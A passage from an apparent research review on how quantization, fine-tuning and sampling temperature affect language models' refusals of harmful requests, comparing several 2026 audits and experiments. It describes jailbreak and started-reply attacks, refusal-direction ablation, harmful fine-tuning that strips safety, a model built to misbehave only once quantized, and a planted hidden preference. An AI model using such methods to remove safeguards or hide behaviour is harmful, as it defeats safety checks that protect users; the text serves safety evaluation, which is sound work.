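The share of correct answers from Mistral's QUIK build fell by almost 20 points, far more than for any other build of either model, including the 2-bit ones. Something probably went wrong with that build in general, which may also explain its poor safety. If so, the reversed ranking reflects one bad build more than a difference in how the two models respond to QUIK. However, the build's AlignScore fell by only 0.012, which complicates this explanation. Some correct answers may have been marked wrong under the stricter measure because of their phrasing.

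The refusal-ablated Llama did worse on both measures than any quantized Llama. Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that safety and factual accuracy might be linked inside the model. A simpler explanation is that removing the refusal direction damaged this copy more generally, although Arditi and colleagues found that this usually does little harm to other abilities. If this copy was damaged, some of its unsafe answers may also come from that damage, which would make it a less clean example of a model that has lost only its refusals.

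### Quantization that involves training

A later version of the paper extends the test to 66 quantized builds and adds two methods that the researchers class as quantization-aware training. One uses the straight-through estimator, which keeps the rounding step in training but ignores it when calculating how to adjust the weights. The other, QLoRA, freezes the quantized weights and trains small added matrices called adapters.

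No method was safest across all models, tests and bit widths. QUIK and AWQ did well at 4 bits, and AQLM and Q-PET did well at 2. Both kinds of quantization could reduce safety, but the two methods that involve training did worse. Le (2026) notes in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* that models quantized with those methods were sometimes less safe than uncensored models.

This reverses the usual ranking for accuracy, but the extra training rather than the low precision may be the cause. Le cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. Fine-tuning on examples that had no harmful content but recast the model as an "absolutely obedient agent" raised it to 87.3%.

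To separate the effects of training and quantization, Le trained adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat and a GPTQ-quantized copy on the same data, which mixed dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate afterwards was 89.4% for the full-precision model and 83.7% for the quantized one, and GPT-4 rated their replies almost equally harmful (4.82 and 4.80 out of 5). Training the quantized model was therefore no more dangerous than training the original, at least when the data contained harmful examples. The low scores that Kharinaev and colleagues reported for QLoRA may also be due more to the training than to the quantization.

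Le also tried SafeLoRA, which compares the trained adapters with a direction of change associated with safety tuning and corrects those that deviate too far from it. This reduced the attack success rate to 0.19% for both models. The quality of the quantized model's summaries hardly changed, scoring 44.1 instead of 44.4 for word overlap with reference summaries. Le did not test whether the corrected models refused harmless requests. Le also gives no figures for either model before fine-tuning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of quantization.

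## Two 2026 audits of 4-bit models that disagree

In the human-rated test by Kharinaev and colleagues, 4-bit quantization lowered the safety score of Llama-3.1-8B by between zero and almost 9 points, depending on the method. Two larger audits from June 2026 disagree more widely. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports that 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds of small models refused harmful requests far less often than the originals, with drops of up to 68 percentage points. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that 4-bit AWQ usually did not make models less safe. Both audits tested ordinary models, but earlier work cited by Kadadekar shows that someone can build a model to pass safety tests at full precision and misbehave once quantized.

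### 51 builds of six small models

Kadadekar asked whether a developer can skip the safety tests when a quantized model still writes well. The audit covers six models: Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), Mistral-7B and phi-2 (2.8 billion). Each model comes in six or seven GGUF versions, from 16 bits per weight (8 bits for the two largest models) down to about 2.5. Kadadekar also made 4-bit GPTQ builds of all six models and 4-bit AWQ builds of all except phi-2, which the AWQ tool could not process. This makes 51 builds in total, including six baselines.

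The quality test uses 735 prompts per build, for tasks such as summarizing, coding and creative writing. Its main measure is BERTScore, which rates how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer. It also uses ROUGE-L, which is based on word sequences the reply shares with the reference, and a coherence score.

The safety test uses 468 prompts, of which 220 measure refusal. Of these, 100 are AdvBench requests, and the other 120 come from 30 more harmful requests, each asked once plainly and three times in a jailbreak. The remaining 248 prompts test truthfulness and social bias.

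Kadadekar calls a build "hidden-danger" if its quality improves or stays within 2 percentage points of the baseline while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. A developer who checked only quality would approve such a build. Nine builds met this definition, seven of them made with AWQ or GPTQ. A tenth narrowly missed it because its BERTScore fell by 2.1 points.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), one of the project reports behind the audit, gives two refusal figures for each of eight of these ten builds. One is based on a list of about 15 refusal phrases, and the other on the judgments of a language model, Gemma 3 12B. The table shows changes from the baseline in percentage points.

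| Build | BERTScore | Refusal (phrase list) | Refusal (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

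The other two are the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Mistral-7B, which lost 15.9 and 12.3 points by the phrase list.

Kadadekar's paper describes Gemma as the source of the main safety labels, but the losses it reports for these builds come from the phrase list. The difference matters most for Llama-3.2-1B. The original model usually opened a refusal with "I can't assist with", while the GPTQ build tended to use "I can't fulfill that", and the phrase list probably misses some of the new wordings. For the AWQ build, the phrase list classed 31.8% of replies as refusals, while the Gemma judge classed 62.6% as refusals. A fall from 100% to 62.6% is still a large loss of safety, but much smaller than the reported loss.

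None of the three GGUF builds in the table lost as many as 10 points by the judge's labels. Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies and reports that this changed none of the ten classifications. But if the classifications are based on the phrase list, a second judge cannot confirm them. The two judges did agree on 89.9% of the labels, which makes the judge-based losses for the Llama models and phi-2 more credible.

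### The GGUF builds

Most GGUF builds changed far less. At Q4_K_M, the common 4-bit format, changes in the refusal rate measured by the phrase list ranged from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 1.4. By the judge's labels, no model's rate changed by more than 2.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B had the 10-point loss, while its BERTScore fell by only 0.9. This build meets the hidden-danger rule as written, but Kadadekar's table omits it. No real danger was missed, because by the judge's labels the build refused every harmful request, as the original model did.

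At about 2.5 bits, the two measures give very different results. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) reports losses of 56.8 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 50.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the phrase list, but only 2.3 and 8.9 with the judge. Neither measure is reliable at this precision because replies are often garbled, which can distort both.

The audit includes no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it cannot measure over-refusal in the usual sense. Kadadekar's "over-refusal" category instead requires quality to fall by at least 5 points and refusal of *harmful* requests to rise by at least 5.

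Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure within each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others, which Kadadekar takes as evidence that quality cannot stand in for safety. But chance alone would produce nearly the same result. If the sign for each of the six models were random, all six would agree in only one pairing in 32, so about 35 of the 36 would be mixed. The individual builds that kept their quality but refused less often are better evidence, provided that quantization caused the change.

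### A screen based on refusal wording

Kadadekar proposes a quick screen for finding builds that need a full safety test. It examines how a model words its refusals, using four features: the share that begin with the most common opening, the share with a unique opening, how evenly the openings are spread (their entropy) and the average length. The score is a weighted sum:

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

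Each φ is the size of one feature's change from the baseline, rescaled from 0 to 1 across the builds in the study. Each weight w is proportional to how strongly that feature correlated with lost refusals in the same builds. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk, and the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43.

The screen put 23 of the 45 non-baseline builds in the low-risk group and flagged all ten hidden-danger or near-hidden-danger builds. This is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere, because Kadadekar chose the features, weights and threshold using the same builds. Kadadekar also tested the screen by leaving out one build at a time, recalculating the weights and scaling from the other 44, and scoring the omitted build. The screen again flagged all ten, but the features and threshold stayed fixed, and the other 44 still included builds of the same model as the omitted one. Kadadekar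 acknowledges the risk of overfitting and says the screen needs recalibrating before use on another system.

It would also save little work, because a developer has to send a model harmful requests and collect the replies to measure how it words its refusals. Counting the refusals on the full set of 220 prompts would identify all ten builds, since they are defined partly by a loss of at least 10 points.

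The internal measurements also did not distinguish builds that lost refusals from builds that kept them. Kadadekar compared the 16-bit, AWQ and GPTQ versions and found that the refusal direction barely moved in any quantized build (cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction). Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, but this was equally true of builds that kept their refusals.

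### Nine models at six temperatures

Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They ran each version at up to six temperatures from 0 to 1 and collected about 322,000 replies from 161 combinations of model, precision and temperature. Six language models together judged the replies.

In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit build's attack success rate was no higher than the original's. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for models with strong safety tuning.

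Temperature was the larger risk. It controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one, and at higher temperatures it chooses the alternatives more often. If a reply can open only with a refusal or with compliance, the chance of compliance is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m/T))

where T is the temperature and m is the decision margin, the amount by which the model's raw score for refusing exceeds its score for complying. With a margin of 2, the model never complies at temperature 0, complies 1.8% of the time at 0.5 and 11.9% of the time at 1. Someone who sends the same request five times at temperature 1 then has a 47% chance of getting at least one compliant reply.

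Prasad and Pal found that the more vulnerable models became much less consistent as the temperature rose. Their measure of how often a model's decision flipped reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where average attack success changed only modestly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found the same tendency in four other models, tested on 876 harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), possibly because some replies were too incoherent to be useful.

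*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased average harm in Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on it in Mistral-based ones.

Prasad and Pal found no consistent sign that quantization and temperature reinforce each other. Their index of the combined effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, which means that the two together usually did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Rounding can reinforce the effect of temperature when it narrows the margin. If it reduced the margin in the example from 2 to 1, compliance would rise from 11.9% to 26.9% at temperature 1 but would not change at temperature 0. A likely reason the audit found no consistent effect is that rounding narrows the margin for some prompts and widens it for others.

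### Models, measures and calibration

The two audits directly conflict only on 4-bit AWQ. All five of Kadadekar's AWQ builds refused less than their baselines, by 14 to 62 points on the phrase list, while seven of Prasad and Pal's nine AWQ builds became no easier to attack. Prasad and Pal used GPTQ only at 8 bits, so their results do not contradict Kadadekar's for 4-bit GPTQ, which include the largest loss.

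Temperature cannot explain this, since Kadadekar ran every model at temperature 0 and Prasad and Pal's range includes that setting. The strength of the original model's safety tuning, which Prasad and Pal emphasize, does not explain Kadadekar's results either. According to the judge, Llama-3.2-1B refused every harmful request before quantization, yet it lost more refusals than phi-2, which had refused only 70%.

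Small models may be more fragile, and the choice of models probably explains part of the gap. Size alone doesn't explain it, though, because Kadadekar's two 7-billion-weight models also lost refusals. One of them apparently had the largest judge-based loss of any AWQ build, 56.8 points.

The audits also measure different things. A garbled or evasive reply lowers the refusal rate but doesn't count as a successful attack. This difference could help explain the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose BERTScore fell by about 13 points with both AWQ and GPTQ. It is a poor explanation for Llama-3.2-1B, whose coherence score rose.

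The choice of judge can widen the gap further. *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6* compared Kadadekar's main judge with Llama 3.1 8B on 12,809 replies. The two agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But specialized safety classifiers such as Llama Guard 3 agreed with the general-purpose judges less often than chance. The classifiers rate the harm in the request and reply together, while the general-purpose judges rate whether the model refused.

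Calibration data could also make two AWQ builds of the same model behave differently. Kadadekar used the default settings, with groups of 128 weights and no safety-related calibration texts. However, AWQ and GPTQ use their calibration data in different ways, and both did badly on the same models. Low precision alone does not explain the results either, because the GGUF builds at about 3.5 bits kept far more of their refusals than the 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. Something else that the AWQ and GPTQ builds shared may be responsible.

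### The same model in different software

Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds, including the baselines, in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp. The AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in software built around the Transformers library. Each AWQ or GPTQ build therefore differs from its baseline in both the quantization and the program used to run it.

The program matters because it wraps each request in a chat template, which adds standing instructions and marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Safety tuning usually uses one particular template. Banterhearts lists each model's own template as the format for all builds, but a GGUF file contains its own copy of the template, which can differ from the one other programs load. Banterhearts concedes that differences between the programs may have contributed to the results.

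The quality scores are a reason to take this seriously. Rounding the weights of Llama-3.2-1B should not improve its writing, but BERTScore rose by more than 8 points with both AWQ and GPTQ, and ROUGE-L rose by 26 and 27 points. A change in how the prompts reached the model could both raise these scores and reduce refusals. Banterhearts suggests that the scores rose because the model complied with harmful requests at length instead of giving short refusals, but this cannot be the reason, because the scores come from a separate set of ordinary tasks.

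phi-2 provides another hint. Its most common opening on harmful requests changed from an apology to "answer 1 research and identify". A model might write this if it were continuing a worksheet and had received no signal that it was in a chat.

An earlier report from the same project, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026), measured how much the software affects refusals. It tested three of the small models at 4 and 8 bits in Ollama, and unquantized in two server programs, vLLM and TGI. In Ollama, the 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B refused 95% of the AdvBench requests and 98% of the jailbreak set. In both vLLM and TGI, the unquantized model refused only 54% of the AdvBench requests and 50% of the jailbreak set.

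Combining the two sets of prompts gives refusal rates that are comparable with Kadadekar's. All figures in this table are percentages from the phrase list.

| Model | 16-bit, Ollama | 16-bit, vLLM | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6 | 51.8 | 31.8 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1 | 75.9 | 59.5 | 36.4 |

For Llama-3.2-1B, moving the unquantized model from Ollama to vLLM lowers the refusal rate by about 42 points. If the software that ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds had the same effect, quantization would account for about 20 of the 62 points lost with AWQ and 26 of the 68 lost with GPTQ. For Llama-3.2-3B, it would account for 8 to 10 of the 21 to 23 points lost.

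These estimates are rough because the AWQ and GPTQ builds did not run in vLLM itself, and part of the drop may again reflect a change in wording that the phrase list missed. The effect also varies by task. Llama-3.2-3B refused fewer jailbreaks in vLLM than in Ollama but more of the plain AdvBench requests. Banterhearts lists the chat template as the most likely cause but did not test it separately.

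The replies suggest that the models received different prompts. The 4-bit and 8-bit builds in Ollama shared 67% of their words on average, while the Ollama builds and the unquantized models in the server programs shared 20% to 28%. Smaller technical differences can also flip labels. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* examined how refusals change when a server processes several requests together in a batch. Standard vLLM reproduced 22 of 55 suspected label changes, and none remained after the researchers turned on a mode that makes the calculation independent of the batch. The paper recommends testing refusal on the exact software and settings that users will have.

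Software does not explain all of the loss, because the refusal rate of the GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-1.5B was almost 40 points lower than even the vLLM figure. That build's quality also fell sharply, so an ordinary quality check would have caught it. The project did not run this comparison for phi-2 or the two 7-billion-weight models, so their losses could be mostly real or mostly due to software. Running the 16-bit originals in the same program and with the same template as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would show which. Prasad and Pal's design is less exposed to this problem, since common server programs can run all three of their formats.

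Until someone runs that control, Kadadekar's results do not justify Banterhearts' advice never to use AWQ or GPTQ where safety matters. The GGUF results are more trustworthy because each build ran in the same program as its baseline. At 4 bits, they match Prasad and Pal's finding that quantization usually changes refusal very little.

*Jagged Robustness* (2026) supports Kadadekar's more general point that good quality scores do not make a safety test unnecessary. It compared a 16-bit baseline with 4-bit quantization on four tests of 300 prompts each. The quantized model fulfilled more harmful requests and was significantly more deceptive, and neither change tracked its ability to follow instructions. Unlike Kaya, neither audit compares quantization with an equally large random change to the weights.

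## Does 4-bit rounding do more than random noise?

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits changes almost all of them slightly, and so would adding random noise of the same size. If safety tuning is so delicate that either change damages it, every 4-bit build would shift a given model's refusals in much the same direction, and the two June 2026 audits would disagree mainly because they tested different models. If the exact pattern of the rounding errors matters instead, two 4-bit builds of the same model can behave differently.

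Kaya tested these explanations on three small chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Gong and colleagues (2024), whom Kaya cites, had earlier compared how rounding and artificial noise of equal size affect general performance. They found similar effects in some model families and different effects in others.

### Changed labels and changed rates

Kaya used two tests. In the started-reply test, each model received 562 harmful requests and Kaya wrote the start of each reply, which makes refusal easier to bypass. In the jailbreak test, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. The tested models always chose the most likely next token. When Kaya regenerated 100 replies with each of two originals, every reply matched the first version, so any difference between builds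 comes from the weights.

Each prompt went to both the original and the compressed build. The shift is the difference between their rates of fulfilling requests. Kaya also tested 8-bit builds to measure how much churn (label changes in either direction) a nearly harmless change produces. These builds predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their replies in the started-reply test matched the originals token for token. The table shows how the judge's labels changed in that test.

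| Model | 8-bit churn (%) | 8-bit shift (points) | 4-bit churn (%) | 4-bit shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | +0.7 | 18.0 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1 | −1.2 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0 | −1.2 | 8.0 | −1.6 |

None of the 8-bit shifts is distinguishable from zero. For Qwen2.5-3B, there were about 29 requests that only the 8-bit build fulfilled and 25 that only the original did. In the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, 104 labels changed, but the changes cancelled out exactly, with 52 in each direction. A measure that counts only lost refusals, such as Li and colleagues' erosion rate, would have recorded 52 of these changes as damage.

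In Llama, sampling alone caused almost as much disagreement between runs as sampling and quantization together. At a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the original model disagreed on 18.9% of the prompts, while a run of the original and one of the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%.

Differences between programs and server settings can also change answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured this in two models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Restarting the server or changing the program, the batch size or the low-level code altered 0% to 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. Quantization altered 0.9% to 2.1% at 8 bits and 3.5% to 5.8% at 4 bits, so the 4-bit effect was clearly larger than the background noise. Most of the changes from quantization did not show up in overall accuracy. In a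 larger set of 31,275 questions, the Q4_K_M build of one model changed the number of correct answers by only six, although 436 decisions got worse.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Qwen2.5-3B was the only model whose behaviour shifted in the started-reply test. By the judge's labels, the original continued into harmful content for 18.0% of the requests and the 4-bit build for 24.2%. The 4-bit build fulfilled 68 requests that the original had not, and stopped fulfilling 33 that the original had. If quantization had no net effect, such an uneven split among those 101 changes would be very unlikely.

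Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which build had written which. By these labels, the shift was +19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The direction is well supported, because among the 101 pairs on which the judge's labels differed, Kaya found only the 4-bit build's reply harmful in 34 and only the original's in 9. The size is much less certain, because those 101 pairs contribute only 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The rest comes from 50 sampled pairs that represent the other 461 prompts. In the largest group, where the judge had found neither reply harmful, 25 pairs represent 393 prompts, so one pair can move the estimate by 2.8 points.

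The judge seems to miss harm in replies that the 128-token limit cuts off. It labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, while the human labels imply 38.3%. Many replies open with something like a refusal, then begin to comply before they are cut off. Kaya counted these as harmful, but the judge often did not. Tripling the limit did not remove the shift on a subset of 150 prompts. However, Kaya was the only annotator and read the two replies of each pair side by side, and a second person might have judged harm differently.

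Llama-3.2-3B shifted the other way, and only in the jailbreak test. The original fulfilled 45.0% of the prompts and the 4-bit build 34.8%, with 54 prompts fulfilled only by the original and 13 only by the 4-bit build. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a million. The 8-bit build showed no significant change. This test has no human labels, but scoring with Llama Guard 3 also showed a drop, of 7.2 points, and the rate fell by 5.0 points on another set of harmful requests.

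The quantized Llama's over-refusal rose too, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. It refused 15.2% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, compared with 9.5% for the original. Kaya had not registered this comparison in advance, and the interval for the increase runs from 1.4 to 10.0 percentage points, so its exact size is uncertain.

Qwen3-4B shows that a first result can mislead. On the 200 jailbreak prompts that Kaya used to decide what to test, its 4-bit build fulfilled 10.0 points more than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was only 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama's drop also shrank on the new prompts, from 14.5 to 10.3 points, but remained clear.

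### Replacing the rounding error

Kaya then added artificial errors to the weights of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to test which property of the error causes the shift. The altered models are still 16-bit, so they save no memory.

Take the earlier example of a weight of 0.12, which 4-bit rounding stores as 0.10 with an error of −0.02. Kaya changed the errors in four ways:

- Reversing the error turns −0.02 into +0.02 and the weight into 0.14.
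- Scaling it by a half or by two gives a weight of 0.11 or 0.08.
- Shuffling gives the weight the error of another weight in its group of 64, so each group keeps the same set of errors in a different order.
- Gaussian noise replaces all the errors with random numbers, scaled so that each row of the weight matrix changes by the same total amount as under rounding.

To check the method, Kaya also added the unaltered rounding errors to the 16-bit weights. This reproduced both shifts (+4.8 points for Qwen and −10.7 for Llama). The table gives each build's shift in the test where its model had shifted, and also includes two other quantization methods.

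| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, started replies | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three builds | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three builds | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

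The shift grew almost in proportion to the error and changed sign when the error did. Neither reversed build differed significantly from the original, but both differed clearly from the default 4-bit build. The six random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the pattern of the error. If any disturbance of this size made these models more compliant or more cautious, the reversed and random errors should have shifted them the same way as the actual rounding error.

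Six random builds per model are too few to settle whether rounding moves refusal *further* than random noise does. Llama's random builds shifted refusal by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The shift from actual rounding lies about 1.8 standard deviations from their average, which is unusual but not extraordinary. For Qwen, the equivalent figure is about 2.8. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts, but not for how much the results might have differed with another six random errors.

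Kaya ran the full set of controls only where the real build had already shifted, and this selection also makes the real builds look more exceptional. If a random build were chosen for its large effect, that effect would probably also reverse when the build's errors were reversed. The reversal and scaling results therefore show that a particular error has a particular effect, which may be equally true of random errors.

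In Llama, the shuffled builds averaged −4.8 points and the Gaussian builds +2.5. Shuffling preserves each group's average error, while Gaussian noise does not, so part of the real shift might come from those averages. With three builds of each kind, the gap could also be due to chance.

A related experiment found that rearranging rounding errors can have large effects. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for pandas by training it on number sequences from a copy of the model that was instructed to prefer pandas. They compared its tendency to name pandas as its favourite animal with that of control models trained on neutral sequences. One 4-bit method, HQQ, raised the difference to about 1.3 times its original size. Another, NF4, reduced it to about 0.3 times, although the two methods' rounding errors were within 4% of each other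 in size. Four random shuffles of the HQQ errors changed the difference to between 0.2 and 1.6 times its original size.

Both quantization results fall within the range of the shuffles, so a random arrangement could have produced either one. However, when Masud and Shefa trained models on text that openly expressed the preference, its strength varied over a range about a fifth as wide. Safety tuning usually teaches refusal openly too, so refusal may also be less sensitive.

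### Warning signs that fail

A cheap measurement that predicted these shifts would spare developers a full safety test. Kaya checked three candidates.

The first was likelihood, the probability that a build assigns to the original model's own replies to harmless prompts. The default 4-bit build assigned each token about 13% less probability than the original for Qwen2.5-3B and only 4% less for Llama-3.2-3B, even though Llama had the larger shift. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, lowered the probability by about 23% for Qwen without changing its behaviour in the started-reply test. The half-error build of Llama lowered it by only about 0.5%, probably too little to show up in a routine check, but fulfilled 5.8 points fewer jailbreaks. Kaya did not run ordinary task benchmarks, so one of those might do better.

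Bits per weight don't explain the shifts either. Two builds of Qwen2.5-3B use 5.0 bits per weight, but the one with groups of 32 weights shifted by +4.1 points, while Q4_K_M shifted by −1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. AWQ uses 4.5 bits per weight, like the default build, and reproduced that build's shift for Qwen but not for Llama.

Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either model, although it changed 15.8% of the labels for Qwen and 11.5% for Llama. This matches the small changes, measured by the judge's labels, that Kadadekar found for the same format. Kaya compared these builds with 16-bit originals also running in llama.cpp, so the choice of program cannot explain the result. The intervals still allow for small effects, including an increase of up to 6 points in fulfilled jailbreaks for Llama.

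The last candidate was the refusal direction, which largely survives quantization. Kaya measured how far each build moved the model's activations along this direction just before the reply. The default 4-bit build moved Qwen2.5-3B away from refusal and Llama slightly towards it, as their behaviour would suggest. But one of Qwen's Gaussian builds moved the activations almost as far as the default build did (−0.66 against −0.80) without significantly changing behaviour. The default build moved them even further in the jailbreak test (−1.42), where Qwen's behaviour had not shifted. In Llama, the double-error build had the largest drop in compliance, yet its activations moved away from refusal. The measurement fits the main results in hindsight, but it could not have identified which builds would change behaviour.

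### Weakly held decisions

A fairly simple explanation for the high churn is that a small change to the weights can tip a decision either way when its margin is narrow.

Suppose quantization adds a random amount to each margin, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability that a decision with margin m flips is then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A tied decision flips half the time, a decision one standard deviation from the boundary flips 15.9% of the time and one that is three away almost never flips.

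Suppose there are 140 prompts and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The original model refuses 100 of them with a margin of 0.5 and complies with the other 40 at a margin of −0.5. Every decision is one standard deviation from the boundary, so about 16 refusals turn into compliance and about 6 compliant replies turn into refusals. Churn is about 16%, and the model complies with about 10 more prompts than before. Each refusal is as likely to flip as each compliant reply, so compliance rises only because the original model refused more prompts than it complied with.

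In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score replies and are used to train other models or pick the best of several answers. They had eight reward models choose between pairs of replies before and after 4-bit quantization. Quantization changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of the choices. In one Llama model with 1 billion weights, it changed 60 choices from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy barely moved even though 4% of the choices changed.

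Between 89% and 100% of the flips occurred within two standard deviations of the boundary. The formula overestimated the number of flips in all 30 combinations of model and method that Shewale and colleagues tested in their main model family, usually by 20% to 45%. It also suggests that small models are more fragile because more of their decisions lie near the boundary. In the Qwen3-based models, 24.9% of decisions lay within two standard deviations of the boundary at 0.6 billion weights, compared with 7.0% at 8 billion.

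The formula worked less well for chat models acting as judges. For Qwen2.5-3B in Kaya's study, it predicted that round-to-nearest would flip 23.6% of the judgments, but 37.6% flipped. Many of the flipped judgments lay three to five standard deviations from the boundary, where random noise should have almost no effect.

In other kinds of decision, flips are also concentrated near the boundary. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined individual token choices in two models that write many tokens at once. Among near-ties, 47% of choices flipped in one model and 51% in the other, as the formula predicts for noise without a preferred direction. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that up to 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score, and that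 uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to flip.

*QuantiBias* (2026) applies the same idea to refusal and argues that models refuse openly harmful requests by a wide margin, which protects those refusals from quantization. Kaya's data fit this. When Qwen2.5-3B began its own replies to the 562 harmful requests, it fulfilled only 1.6% of them before quantization and 4.3% after. Starting the reply for the model presumably brings many more decisions close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so quantization can change more of them.

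### Shrinking margins and the direction of a shift

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose that quantization mainly shrinks decision margins instead of adding random noise to them. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that this account predicted the flip rates of 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, give the relationship as

m′ ≈ c · m + b

where m is the original margin, m′ is the margin after quantization, c measures the shrinkage and b is an offset that moves every margin by the same amount.

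Shrinkage makes a decision easier for noise to flip, but cannot flip it by itself. If every margin halves, a margin of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and the model still refuses. In the example above, halving the margins before adding the same noise would raise the flips from 16 and 6 to about 31 and 12. The offset can flip decisions without any noise, and it always pushes them in one direction.

The evidence on shrinkage is mixed. Khan and Tiwari tested the formula on a small model that selects answers from a list. A linear fit predicted the flip rates caused by rounding to within 1.1 points, but the margins had shifted by an offset rather than shrunk. Shewale and colleagues did find shrinkage in reward models, but accounting for it did not improve their predictions of which decisions would flip.

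Neither independent noise nor shrinkage explains why Kaya's shifts changed direction. Reversing the sign of independent noise makes no difference on average, since positive and negative values are equally likely. The example would still lose more refusals than it gained. If such noise explained the shifts, Qwen's reversed and random builds should also have become more compliant, because the original refused far more of the requests than it fulfilled. Instead, the reversed build's estimate was −3.0 points, and the random builds averaged close to zero.

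Independent noise could explain at most the part of a shift that stays the same when the rounding error is reversed. Averaging the shifts from the real and reversed errors puts this part at +1.6 points for Qwen and −3.3 points for Llama, about a quarter and a third of their respective shifts.

An offset fits Kaya's results better. Suppose that rounding in the example also lowers every margin by 0.25. About 31 refusals and 3 compliant replies then flip, so the model complies with about 28 more prompts. Reversing the error should raise every margin by 0.25. About 7 refusals and 12 compliant replies then flip, so the model complies with about 6 fewer prompts. As in Kaya's experiment, reversing the error changes the direction of the shift in compliance, and the reversed shift is smaller, as it was in both models.

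Such an offset could arise if the same weights influence many refusal decisions. For small errors, the change in a margin is roughly the sum of each weight's error times its influence on the margin, so the margins of prompts that depend on the same weights tend to shift together. A random error might shift those margins in either direction, which would explain why individual random builds shifted by several points while their average stayed near zero.

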